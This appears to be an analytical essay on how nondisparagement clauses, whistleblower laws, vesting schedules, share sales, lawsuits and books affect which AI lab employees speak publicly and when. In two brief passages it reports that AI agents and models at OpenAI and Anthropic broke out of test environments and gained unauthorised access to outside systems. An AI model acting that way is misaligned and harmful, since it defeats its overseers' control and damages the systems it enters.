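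Summaries of the Post's report differ on what the new contracts contain. The A.V. Club describes Google as removing the clause, whereas Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) reports Google as saying that the clause no longer applies after employment ends, which would still bar new recruits from disparaging Google while they work there. Google's assurance about enforcement covers only people who have left, so under either account current staff on old contracts have little protection.

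The protest is good evidence that the clause exists, especially since Google responded by describing how it was changing its contracts. It is weaker evidence of how many people at DeepMind want to criticise the company. Dozens of people took part, out of a workforce of thousands, and those who join a discussion about a clause are likely to be the ones who mind it most. Someone can also object to the clause on principle without having a complaint about DeepMind's approach to AI.

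Unlike departing OpenAI employees, DeepMind's staff signed before they had worked at the company. New recruits don't yet know whether they will have anything to criticise, so they have little reason to turn down a good job over the clause. The clause may still deter a few people who feel strongly about speaking freely, in which case DeepMind's workforce contained fewer potential critics from the start.

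Changing only the new contracts creates another bias. If people who leave abide by the old contracts, the most recent joiners will be freest to criticise DeepMind, while longer-serving employees, who can compare how it behaves now with how it behaved several years ago, will remain bound. Outsiders might then hear many complaints about DeepMind in 2026 but very little about whether it had become better or worse.

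### What the law protects

When TIME interviewed Kokotajlo and Saunders in June 2024, the US had no whistleblower law specifically for AI. Kokotajlo argued that existing protections were of little use because they mostly covered reports of lawbreaking, and few laws applied to the most dangerous things an AI company might do. Legislators have since addressed part of this problem.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Main limits |
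|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 | Anyone who knows of a possible breach of US securities law | The SEC | Doesn't cover dangers unrelated to securities law |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | State and federal authorities, and certain people inside the company | Leaves out most other staff, and statements to the press |
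| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, including contractors | Their employer and the authorities, or the public in limited cases | Requires a suspected breach of EU law |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger | Their employer and regulators, or the press under strict conditions | Doesn't protect general criticism |

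An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency about possible violations. The rule became more relevant to Anthropic when the company sold shares to the public, because a false statement about safety in its investor documents might break securities law. An employee who thought they had found such a statement could report it to the SEC whatever their contract said, but the rule would not protect them for posting it on X.

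SB 53 goes further than California's general whistleblower law because it covers some dangers that aren't illegal. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But a recruiter, or an engineer who works on making models cheaper to run, often won't count as a covered employee. They can still use the general law if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law.

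US labour law also limits what employers can put in severance agreements. In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case about laid-off hospital workers, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The ruling rests on employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, so it more clearly helps an engineer who wants to discuss long hours than one who wants to warn the public about a model. It generally excludes supervisors and managers. The Board also tends to reverse its rulings when its political majority changes, so employees can't count on this one lasting.

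California restricts agreements that would stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. It also requires employers who offer a separation agreement to tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. A seven-day deadline can meet that minimum.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give federal protection to people who report AI-related dangers to the government or within their company. It would cover reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no other law had been broken, and would bar employers from using contracts to make people waive their rights. Congress had still not passed it when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch wrote in 2026 about what its first AI whistleblower law should contain.

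The European and British laws can protect some public statements. Under the EU directive, a worker is protected in going public if an earlier report to the authorities led to no appropriate action, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. DeepMind's London staff rely instead on British law, which voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, including one about a danger to someone's health or safety. But a disclosure to a newspaper has to meet much stricter conditions than one to an employer, and an opinion such as "Google is racing ahead too fast" would probably not qualify.

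### Whose speaking rate changes

These laws mainly protect people who report concerns to an employer or an official, and most such reports never become public. The laws could therefore make a lab safer while doing little to help outsiders learn what its staff think. They could even reduce the number of public critics, because a safety researcher who trusts California's attorney general to investigate has less need to talk to a journalist. A researcher whose report leads nowhere may still go public later.

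Nondisparagement clauses affect the public record more directly, because they make only critics less likely to speak. OpenAI's clause discouraged criticism from former employees, particularly those with a lot of vested equity. Anthropic's mainly discouraged criticism from people who received severance pay, and DeepMind's still discourages it from people who joined before the contracts changed.

Confidentiality clauses probably restrict people in proportion to what they know. A safety researcher who has seen a troubling test result has more to keep confidential than a salesperson who has read about it in a newspaper. If the salesperson can give an opinion freely and the researcher can't give the evidence behind theirs, the public will hear too little from the people with the best evidence.

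When a company drops its nondisparagement clause, as in the earlier example, public criticism can increase without any change in opinion. This may explain some of the criticism of OpenAI in the summer of 2024. It's impossible to say how much, because several safety researchers had also just resigned and the agreements themselves had given people a new reason to be angry.

### Why an unenforced clause can still deter

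None of the three labs is known to have sued a former employee for disparagement, and some of the agreements would probably have failed in court. Barnes later received legal advice that OpenAI's agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI had offered departing employees only equity they already owned.

But departing employees can be deterred even if they don't expect to lose in court. Suppose someone holds $2 million in shares and thinks that criticising the company would create a 2% chance of it blocking them from selling. Criticism then has an expected cost of $40,000, before legal fees, and usually brings the critic no money. A risk-averse person would consider this worse than a certain loss of $40,000, because the shares are most of what they own.

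Companies' assurances may not remove this risk. OpenAI told some former employees it was releasing them from the clause, but told others only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, an intention it could later change. Even Barnes's release came in an informal email, although the original agreement required any modification to be in writing and signed by both parties.

Some people also keep agreements that no court would enforce, or that the company would never sue over. Barnes wanted a reputation for honouring agreements, partly so that labs would continue to trust METR with confidential information.

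One anonymous DeepMind employee was harsher about Google's clause, telling the Post that if it isn't enforceable, the purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Inertia could also explain why Google hasn't changed the old contracts, since lawyers often reuse standard terms and rewriting thousands of agreements takes work. But the clause can frighten people whatever Google's reason for keeping it. If the company has no plans to use it, it would give up little by granting a written release to everyone who signed.

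Saunders signed OpenAI's agreement to keep the right to sell his shares. The company later told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but when he gave TIME an interview in June 2024, he said that doing so might still prevent him from ever accessing vested equity worth millions of dollars.

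## Who leaves, and how many leavers say anything

Saunders and Kokotajlo are well known because they spoke publicly. To judge how typical they are, an outsider needs to know roughly how many people leave the labs, why they leave, and how many of them speak publicly about their former employer.

### How fast staff leave

The labs don't publish attrition rates, so the available figures come from firms that track people's careers through public information. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of new employees still at each company two years later. Zeki Data, a British company, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported how many such people each company hired for every one who left.

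| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention figures are mostly of historical interest. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says they cover employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023. This is more plausible than Fortune's (2025) description of them as covering people hired over the previous two years, which would include people who had been there for a few weeks. Anthropic was tiny then. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that its headcount grew from 85 to 300, evidently in 2023, while OpenAI's grew from 375 to 770. If SignalFire's Anthropic group was around 85 people, the company's two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to about two people,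 and the whole group would be less than 2% of Anthropic's present staff.

Zeki's ratios are newer, but they measure hires per departure, not attrition rates. Two labs with 1,000 researchers each might both lose 100 a year. If one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, even though staff are equally likely to leave either lab.

Combining a lab's ratio of hires to departures with its growth rate gives its departure rate. If a lab hires R people for each one who leaves, it gains R − 1 people per departure, so departures equal net growth divided by R − 1. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022. If 2025 was a typical year, departures equalled about 7% of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and 21% of OpenAI's. These estimates are rough, but they rank the two labs in the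 same order as SignalFire's. This method doesn't work for DeepMind, because its ratio is for a single quarter and had fallen from about 12 in 2023, while its growth rate is an average over several years.

For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the only data are departures of named people. Nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had left by mid-March 2026, following about a dozen senior engineers, according to Fortune (2026). The other two had reportedly left by the end of the month (The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026)). By contrast, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were set to share control of just over half the votes on most shareholder matters when the company went public, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But founders are few and very rich, so whether they stay or leave is weak evidence about ordinary engineers.

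### Do safety staff leave faster?

The best-known figure about safety staff is more than two years old. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety is the attempt to keep it under control. Kokotajlo described people leaving steadily during 2024, so the team had lost nearly half its members in under eight months.

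Kokotajlo counted 14 departures from a group of 30 over eight months, which is far above OpenAI's normal rate. SignalFire found that the company lost a third of its new employees over two years. If those losses were evenly spread, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months.

A second comparison is DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, the company's system for predicting protein structures. Zeki found that 13 of its 29 named authors had since left the company. That is almost the same proportion, but the departures took about five years.

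Kokotajlo's count has weaknesses, since he had left in April, was a critic of the company, and decided who counted as working on AGI safety. However, an author list gives an independent check. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from its main AGI safety team, has 12 authors. Five of them (Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu) are among the departures that Goldman lists, and OpenAI had fired two others in April 2024 over an alleged leak. So seven of the 12 were gone within nine months of the paper's publication, and Kokotajlo's "nearly half" looks about right.

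I would be a mistake to stretch this into a rule about safety staff.

2024 was an exceptional year at OpenAI. The board had just fired and rehired Sam Altman, and in May the company dissolved the team that Leike and Sutskever led. Some of its members moved to other teams and continued similar work. There is no comparable count for OpenAI since then, or for the other labs. In the summer of 2026, three safety researchers left DeepMind and publicly explained why, but the size of their team isn't public, and DeepMind was losing researchers of every kind.

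### Dissent or a better offer

Kokotajlo thought his former colleagues were "individually giving up", though he admitted he couldn't speak for all of them. At least one disagreed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is also on Goldman's list, said when he left for Anthropic that a lack of support for safety research was not the reason.

Moves between labs can support either reading. According to SignalFire, eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes former employees who say that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. People who followed them to Anthropic may have moved for other reasons.

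Part of the imbalance is due to the labs' sizes, though. If SignalFire counted raw moves, and staff at both labs were equally likely to switch, OpenAI's 770 people and Anthropic's 300 would produce about 2.6 moves towards Anthropic for each one back. The remaining factor of three could reflect safety, but SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers and the popularity of its products with developers. Anthropic's shares were also about to become extremely valuable.

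DeepMind's recent departures also suggest that people often leave for reasons other than safety. In the year to August 2026, 25% of leavers went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, neither an obvious choice for someone who thinks DeepMind is careless. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers, low morale, the chance to own stock before a public listing, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google. Such complaints are dissent, but they aren't warnings about safety, and someone frustrated that Google is behind may well want it to move faster.

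People who turn down other labs give much clearer evidence. Josh Engels, who worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, refused offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR instead, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*. A bigger salary can't explain that choice. Engels had enjoyed the job at DeepMind but thought there was a real chance of AI causing serious harm within five years.

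Some exits are due to illness. *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026) reports that Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, stepped back in July 2026 because of a chronic illness, and that the company's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, left in April to recover from cancer. The article still presents both exits as part of a wave of departures that should worry investors.

### What 37 leavers said

The table below covers 37 researchers, engineers and technical founders whose departures between 2024 and 2026 attracted attention. It sorts them by what they are known to have said about the company or its industry within roughly six months of leaving.

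| Public statement | Number | Leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly critical | 7 | OpenAI: Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike (2024), Tom Cunningham (2025), Zoë Hitzig (2026). DeepMind: Alex Turner, Bilal Chughtai (2026). Anthropic: Jacob Coxon (2026) |
| Mixed or ambiguous | 2 | DeepMind: Josh Engels (2026). Anthropic: Mrinank Sharma (2026) |
| Mainly favourable | 5 | OpenAI: Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman (2024), Calvin French-Owen (2025). xAI: Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba (2026) |
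| No judgement in the coverage | 23 | OpenAI: seven safety researchers (2024), Xi Yin, Ruochen Wang (2026). DeepMind: Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou (2024), David Silver, Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and six others (2026). xAI: Toby Pohlen, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen (2026) |

The seven critics' complaints varied. Kokotajlo, Leike and Coxon objected to how their own employer handled the risks of advanced AI. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to "shiny products". Chughtai warned about the whole industry, citing an incident at OpenAI rather than DeepMind in which AI agents reportedly escaped and hacked another company.

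The other three had different concerns. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes lobbying the chief scientist over lunch and drafting limits on government use in a failed attempt to stop Google from signing an AI contract with the Pentagon. Hitzig, an economist, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. Cunningham, also an economist, thought that OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy for the company. Counting all seven as insiders warning about a lab's safety practices more than doubles the real number.

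Cunningham's case is also unusual because the criticism was in a farewell message to colleagues and became public through Wired's reporting. There may be many more such messages that nobody leaked.

Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, is hard to classify. Sharma wrote in the resignation letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI, and described repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions. Many readers took this as an accusation against Anthropic. It could be one, but Sharma named no decision that the company got wrong, and planned to study poetry.

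French-Owen, an engineer who helped to build OpenAI's coding agent, published the most informative of the favourable accounts, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). French-Owen writes that no personal drama lay behind the departure, and praises the company but also describes the confusion that came with rapid growth. The others mostly left short farewells. Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, reports that Wu and Ba both spoke positively about xAI and that Ba thanked Musk. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely, but he reportedly had a mutual nondisparagement agreement. Such an agreement doesn't require praise, but readers can't know what he would have said without one.

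### What the sample misses

Critics make up half of the 14 people with a clear or partial judgement, but only 19% of all 37. Neither figure is an estimate of what leavers think, because the table leaves out ordinary engineers who left quietly. Most of the critics are in it because they criticised. Few newspapers would have reported Chughtai's change of job without the warning. Most of those who stayed silent were included because they were already eminent, like Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold.

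The totals are also sensitive to who is counted. Adding two other well-known critics of OpenAI, Saunders and Steven Adler, would raise the critics' share of those who spoke from 50% to 56%. People listed under "no judgement in the coverage" may also have spoken publicly. Yin announced on social media an early end to the job in order to explore new directions, according to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026). Others may have posted thanks that journalists didn't quote, so the table probably undercounts admirers.

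Some employees who leave quietly speak publicly later. Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov, two of the seven safety researchers who said nothing notable when they left OpenAI in 2024, joined other former employees in a court brief against the company's restructuring the following spring.

By a rough estimate, few people who leave Anthropic speak publicly, whether by name or anonymously. Anthropic gained about 4,360 employees between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If it hired 22 people for every one who left, as Zeki found for researchers in 2025, about 210 people left in that time. If the company-wide ratio was only 5 to 1, about 1,090 left. Sharma and Coxon spoke by name, and three former employees spoke anonymously to Nolan for the article on Anthropic's culture. Even if all three left during this period, the five speakers would be between 0.5% and 2.4% of leavers.

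The figure for OpenAI is similar, at about 2%. The LessWrong post on its exit agreements counted more than 500 former staff in 2024, and at most 11 of them signed that June's open letter. Others will have spoken elsewhere, but speaking would be normal only if these counts missed dozens of people at each lab.

### What exit does to the people who remain

Leaving puts critics where they can speak. Turner spent months arguing inside Google, and the public got the full story only afterwards.

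Departures also change the group left behind. Suppose that 20 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff thought the company was being careless, and that 13 of those 20 and one of the other ten left. Critics would fall from 67% of the team to 44%. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey of the remaining 16 would find that most of them did not think OpenAI was careless.

At a lab that is growing fast, however, hiring matters more than exit. Suppose that 40% of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were critics, and that only 10% of the people it has hired since are. If nobody had left, critics would now be about 15% of the staff. If half of the original critics had left and Anthropic had replaced them with typical new hires, the figure would be about 12%. Hiring would account for 25 points of the fall and exit for three. (The new hires could equally be more worried than the old guard, in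 which case growth would push the figure up.)

Something similar may explain the dispute over Anthropic's culture. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and the former employees who spoke to Nolan said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. A person who joined in 2021 and one who joined in 2026 could each sincerely hold one of these views, because they would have worked with very different colleagues.

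OpenAI is a better-documented example. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that the company was pushing aside people whose main concern was AGI. French-Owen arrived in May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved its AGI safety team, and later wrote that safety was a bigger part of the company than outsiders might guess. But French-Owen also saw more work on practical dangers, such as abuse and help with bioweapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI seeking power. The two accounts are largely compatible, because Kokotajlo was describing a change that French-Owen was not there to see, and a newcomer who found plenty of safety work had no reason to think anything was missing.

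Kokotajlo suggested that the people who stay may also change their minds. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on everyone's incentives. If so, each departure leaves the remaining doubters a little more isolated. But many people who stayed probably never shared the leavers' fears. Plenty of prominent AI researchers outside OpenAI thought at the time that those fears were overblown, and groupthink doesn't explain why employees who had always agreed with them were content.

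Dissenters don't always leave, and those who can win an argument have a good reason to stay. Curi reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised.

The most useful witnesses to what changed at OpenAI would be people who worked on AGI safety there at the start of 2024 and never left, because they saw the company before and after. Kokotajlo counted about 16 of them as of that August, including some of his friends.

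## When insiders speak: vesting, share sales, lawsuits and books

Some employees speak on the day they resign, while others wait a year, as Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov did. The timing may suggest what held them back. If money keeps people quiet, critical accounts should cluster just after vesting dates and share sales, when speakers have less to lose. If events prompt people to speak, the accounts should instead follow incidents, product launches and controversial contracts, regardless of what shares the speakers own.

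The two predictions are hard to tell apart because an employee who plans to leave anyway may wait for a vesting date or a share sale, much as bankers wait for their annual bonus. Anything they say on leaving will then follow the payout, even if money had no influence on what they were willing to say. Tone helps a little in distinguishing the two. If holding shares keeps critics quiet, a sale should be followed mainly by criticism, but if the sale only affects when people leave, friendly farewells should follow it too.

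Vesting cliffs are also hard to study because each employee's cliff is timed from the day they joined. At a company that hires every week, somebody passes the cliff every week, so public statements would not cluster around particular dates even if every critic waited for their first shares before speaking. Testing whether critics wait requires each speaker's start date. Tender offers and stock market listings are easier to study because they affect many people at once.

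### The equity calendar

OpenAI has removed its vesting cliff, the time new hires must wait before receiving any equity. It cut the wait from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI made a similar change in summer 2025. OpenAI's stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their job before they received any equity, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). OpenAI presumably meant risks in their work, but the change also means that employees give up less equity if they resign early.

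According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic still had a six-month vesting cliff in September 2026. With a six-month cliff, someone who leaves after four months keeps none of their grant, rather than the twelfth they would keep under a four-year schedule with monthly vesting and no cliff.

The main dates for the two companies are below.

| Date | Company | Change for staff |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | Tender offer valuing the company at more than $80 billion, after a delay from November 2023 |
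| December 2024 | OpenAI | SoftBank, a Japanese investor, offers to buy about $1.5 billion of shares |
| Spring 2025 | Anthropic | Buyback for current and former staff with two years' service |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Cliff for new hires falls to six months |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Cliff abolished |
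| February 2026 | Anthropic | Tender offer of $5 billion to $6 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Public listing, with limited sales by staff from the first day |
| December 2026 to February 2027 | Anthropic | Further shares may become available for sale |

A tender offer reduces some people's financial dependence on their company much more than others'. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, eligible people could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anyone who had joined in the previous two years was ineligible. Someone with $5 million in shares could sell $1 million, leaving 80% of their holding tied to the company's value. A founder with $1 billion could sell only 0.2% of theirs.

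During its long preparation for the listing, Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration with the US securities regulator. The notice was only a few sentences long because US law limits what a company may say publicly while it prepares to sell shares. Companies usually warn their staff about these limits, so contented employees may also have said less than usual in public that summer and autumn.

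After a listing, a lock-up agreement normally stops insiders from selling for about 180 days. Anthropic considered a longer period, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, but its eventual terms were more generous to staff. In addition to the first-day sales, further restricted shares could become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Those dates fall between mid-December 2026 and early February 2027, and caps and other conditions apply.

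A group that included current and former employees and consultants could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83. EconoTimes reports that about 1.03 billion stock units had not yet met their service condition on the day of the listing. At $83 each, these units were worth about $85 billion, and their holders would generally have to keep working at Anthropic to receive the shares. The listing therefore most benefited people with vested shares, such as former employees and long-serving staff, while giving recent hires a stronger financial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

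OpenAI's staff can't yet sell their shares on a public market, because the company has put off its listing, probably until 2027, according to Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, listed in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Google DeepMind's staff wait for shares to vest but don't depend on a tender offer to sell them, because shares in the lab's parent company have traded publicly since 2004.

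### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

The next day, he gave Axios an interview, which Mills (2026) describes in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

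The timing counts against the simplest version of the money theory, in which critics wait until they have been paid. Two more months would have brought Coxon his first Anthropic shares. They would also have taken him past the expected date of the listing, which The Standard's report in late August put in late September or early October. (It slipped to November, when he would still have been in time for it.)

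Events explain the timing better. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon told Axios that recent incidents of this kind made the danger evident. But he resigned weeks after the disclosures, and his other main reason was competitive pressure, which isn't tied to a particular date.

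Money may still have played a part. Coxon had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, evidently most of it at OpenAI, and the equity he kept from OpenAI may have made Anthropic's easier to give up. A colleague with the same opinions but no earlier lab job might have waited until November or said nothing. Outsiders would never hear of that colleague, so Coxon's case can't show how often money keeps people quiet.

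Some forfeitures also cost more than others. Anyone who left Anthropic after four months, even for a better-paid job, would have lost their unvested shares. Kokotajlo expected to lose vested shares that made up most of his family's wealth, which was a much more unusual sacrifice.

#### What giving up equity shows

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. He was answering a common suspicion that AI companies and their staff talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. The forfeited equity is good evidence against that in his case, because a researcher exaggerating to raise the value of Anthropic's shares would have stayed long enough to own some.

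His OpenAI equity complicates this a little, because frightening talk about AI might also advertise OpenAI. But a viral accusation of recklessness seems more likely to harm the companies named in it, and Coxon named both. If so, he gave up one asset and risked damaging another, so it is hard to see the posts as anything but sincere.

None of this makes the accusation accurate. People can believe something strongly enough to give up money for it and still be wrong. One researcher might forfeit $1 million because they think a lab is moving too fast to be safe, while another might forfeit the same sum because they think the lab is so cautious that patients will die waiting for new medicines. Both would be sincere, and a reader who relied on the size of the sacrifice would have to believe two conflicting claims.

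What the speaker was in a position to see is a better guide to accuracy. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is an argument about incentives, which outsiders can judge about as well as insiders. He was mainly predicting where competition would lead, so descriptions of his resignation as an attack on Anthropic's safety practices need qualifying.

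Some of his other claims did rely on inside experience. He said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helped justify pushing ahead. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the endorsements of a few colleagues can't establish how common that belief is. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders think.

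The headlines overstated his experience at Anthropic. Fortune's headline refers to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but according to the article, he split those years between two companies. Anyone who read only the headline would think he had spent nine times as long at Anthropic as he had.

### Volunteered and compelled evidence in court

Lawsuits can force people to give accounts they would never have volunteered, at times set by the case. The best example is Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission.

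In April 2025, twelve former employees voluntarily offered the court a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure. They argued that control by the nonprofit was essential to the company's mission, and that OpenAI had relied on it when recruiting people like them. Markov went further in a separate declaration and called Altman a person of low integrity. Four of the twelve (Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright) had also signed the open letter of June 2024. The letter and the brief together have 25 signatures from at most 21 people, so counting signatures would overstate the number of critics.

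Ilya Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI in his farewell message in May 2024. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath for most of a day in a pretrial deposition, which he had not volunteered for. He confirmed that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever may have regained some trust in the company between the memo and his farewell, but a reader who took the farewell as a full statement of his views on OpenAI's leadership would have been badly misled.

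Compelled testimony can come from people who may not have chosen to speak, since a witness can't simply decline to appear. Nondisparagement clauses largely don't prevent it, because a private contract can't excuse a witness from answering truthfully under subpoena. Lying under oath is a crime, and the other side can test each answer. Such questioning weakened Sutskever's accusations. He said that many of his examples had come from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and conceded that he had not checked some of them with the people involved.

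But the lawyers choose witnesses who can help prove or disprove a legal claim, so they questioned founders, executives and former directors, including Murati. The case went to trial in 2026. An engineer who had spent three quiet years testing models had little to offer either side, however typical that experience was. Even if all the witnesses told the truth, their testimony could cover a few months of conflict among a dozen powerful people and reveal almost nothing about the other staff.

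Testimony also depends on which questions lawyers ask. Musk's lawyers wanted examples of dishonesty, so they had no reason to ask Sutskever which safety decisions OpenAI had handled well. Lawyers also tell their own witnesses to answer only what is asked. The public mainly sees the parts of a transcript that one side chose to file or read out in court, except for anything the judge agreed to keep sealed.

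Lawsuits also reveal more about some labs than others. Musk runs a rival AI company and could afford years of litigation against OpenAI. A lab without such a determined opponent might have an equally damaging memo in its files, so the amount of embarrassing testimony about OpenAI is poor evidence that its leaders behaved worse than those at other labs.

### Books and the dates they hide

Two books about OpenAI came out on 20 May 2025. For *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews for *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman.

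Hao interviewed at least 90 OpenAI insiders, far more than the people who signed the open letter or the court brief, who numbered at most 21. Journalists who spend years on a book can approach people who would never post on X, and can promise them anonymity. Some of those people will have no strong opinion, so the group is less one-sided than one made up entirely of volunteers. But Hao still needed them to agree to talk, and readers don't know who refused.

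Readers can infer little from a book's publication date about when its sources spoke. Hao first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, so a book published in 2025 could combine a remark from that year with one made after the board fired Altman in November 2023. A source might have spoken before a share sale, after it, or both. Someone who dated insider accounts by publication would see two books in May 2025 and might attribute them to that month's product launches, although the interviews were finished well before.

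OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao's book, but Altman gave Hagey interviews. Staff who wanted to stay on good terms with the company had more reason to talk to Hagey, so any difference in tone between the books could reflect their sources as well as their authors.

Testimony later provided a rare check on some of this anonymous sourcing. In an extract from *The Optimist* published in March 2025, Hagey reported that Sutskever had sent the directors long documents about Altman, and that Murati had supplied much of the evidence. Sutskever confirmed both points under oath that October. The anonymous sources were right on both points, but that doesn't mean they were typical of OpenAI's staff.

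A company can also restrict an author after a book is published. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025, more than seven years after she left. Meta called it false and out of date and took her to private arbitration over a nondisparagement clause in her severance agreement. Within days, the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book while the dispute continued. The arbitrator did not rule on whether the book was true, and the order did not bind the publisher, which kept selling it.

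This order probably increased the audience for *Careless People*, which became a bestseller with help from the publicity. But it also prevented Wynn-Williams from giving interviews in which journalists might have tested her claims or asked about things the book left out. She did testify to a Senate subcommittee that April. None of the three main frontier labs is known to have enforced such a clause in this way, but their former employees now know that another large technology company has.

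### Thirteen accounts against the calendars

The table lists thirteen accounts alongside the nearest relevant share dates and events. It leaves out the books because outsiders can't determine when the interviews for them took place.

| Account | Date | Share dates | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | About three months after a tender offer | Days after the launch of GPT-4o |
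| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, in Vox | May 2024 | About three months after a tender offer | Days after Leike and Sutskever resigned |
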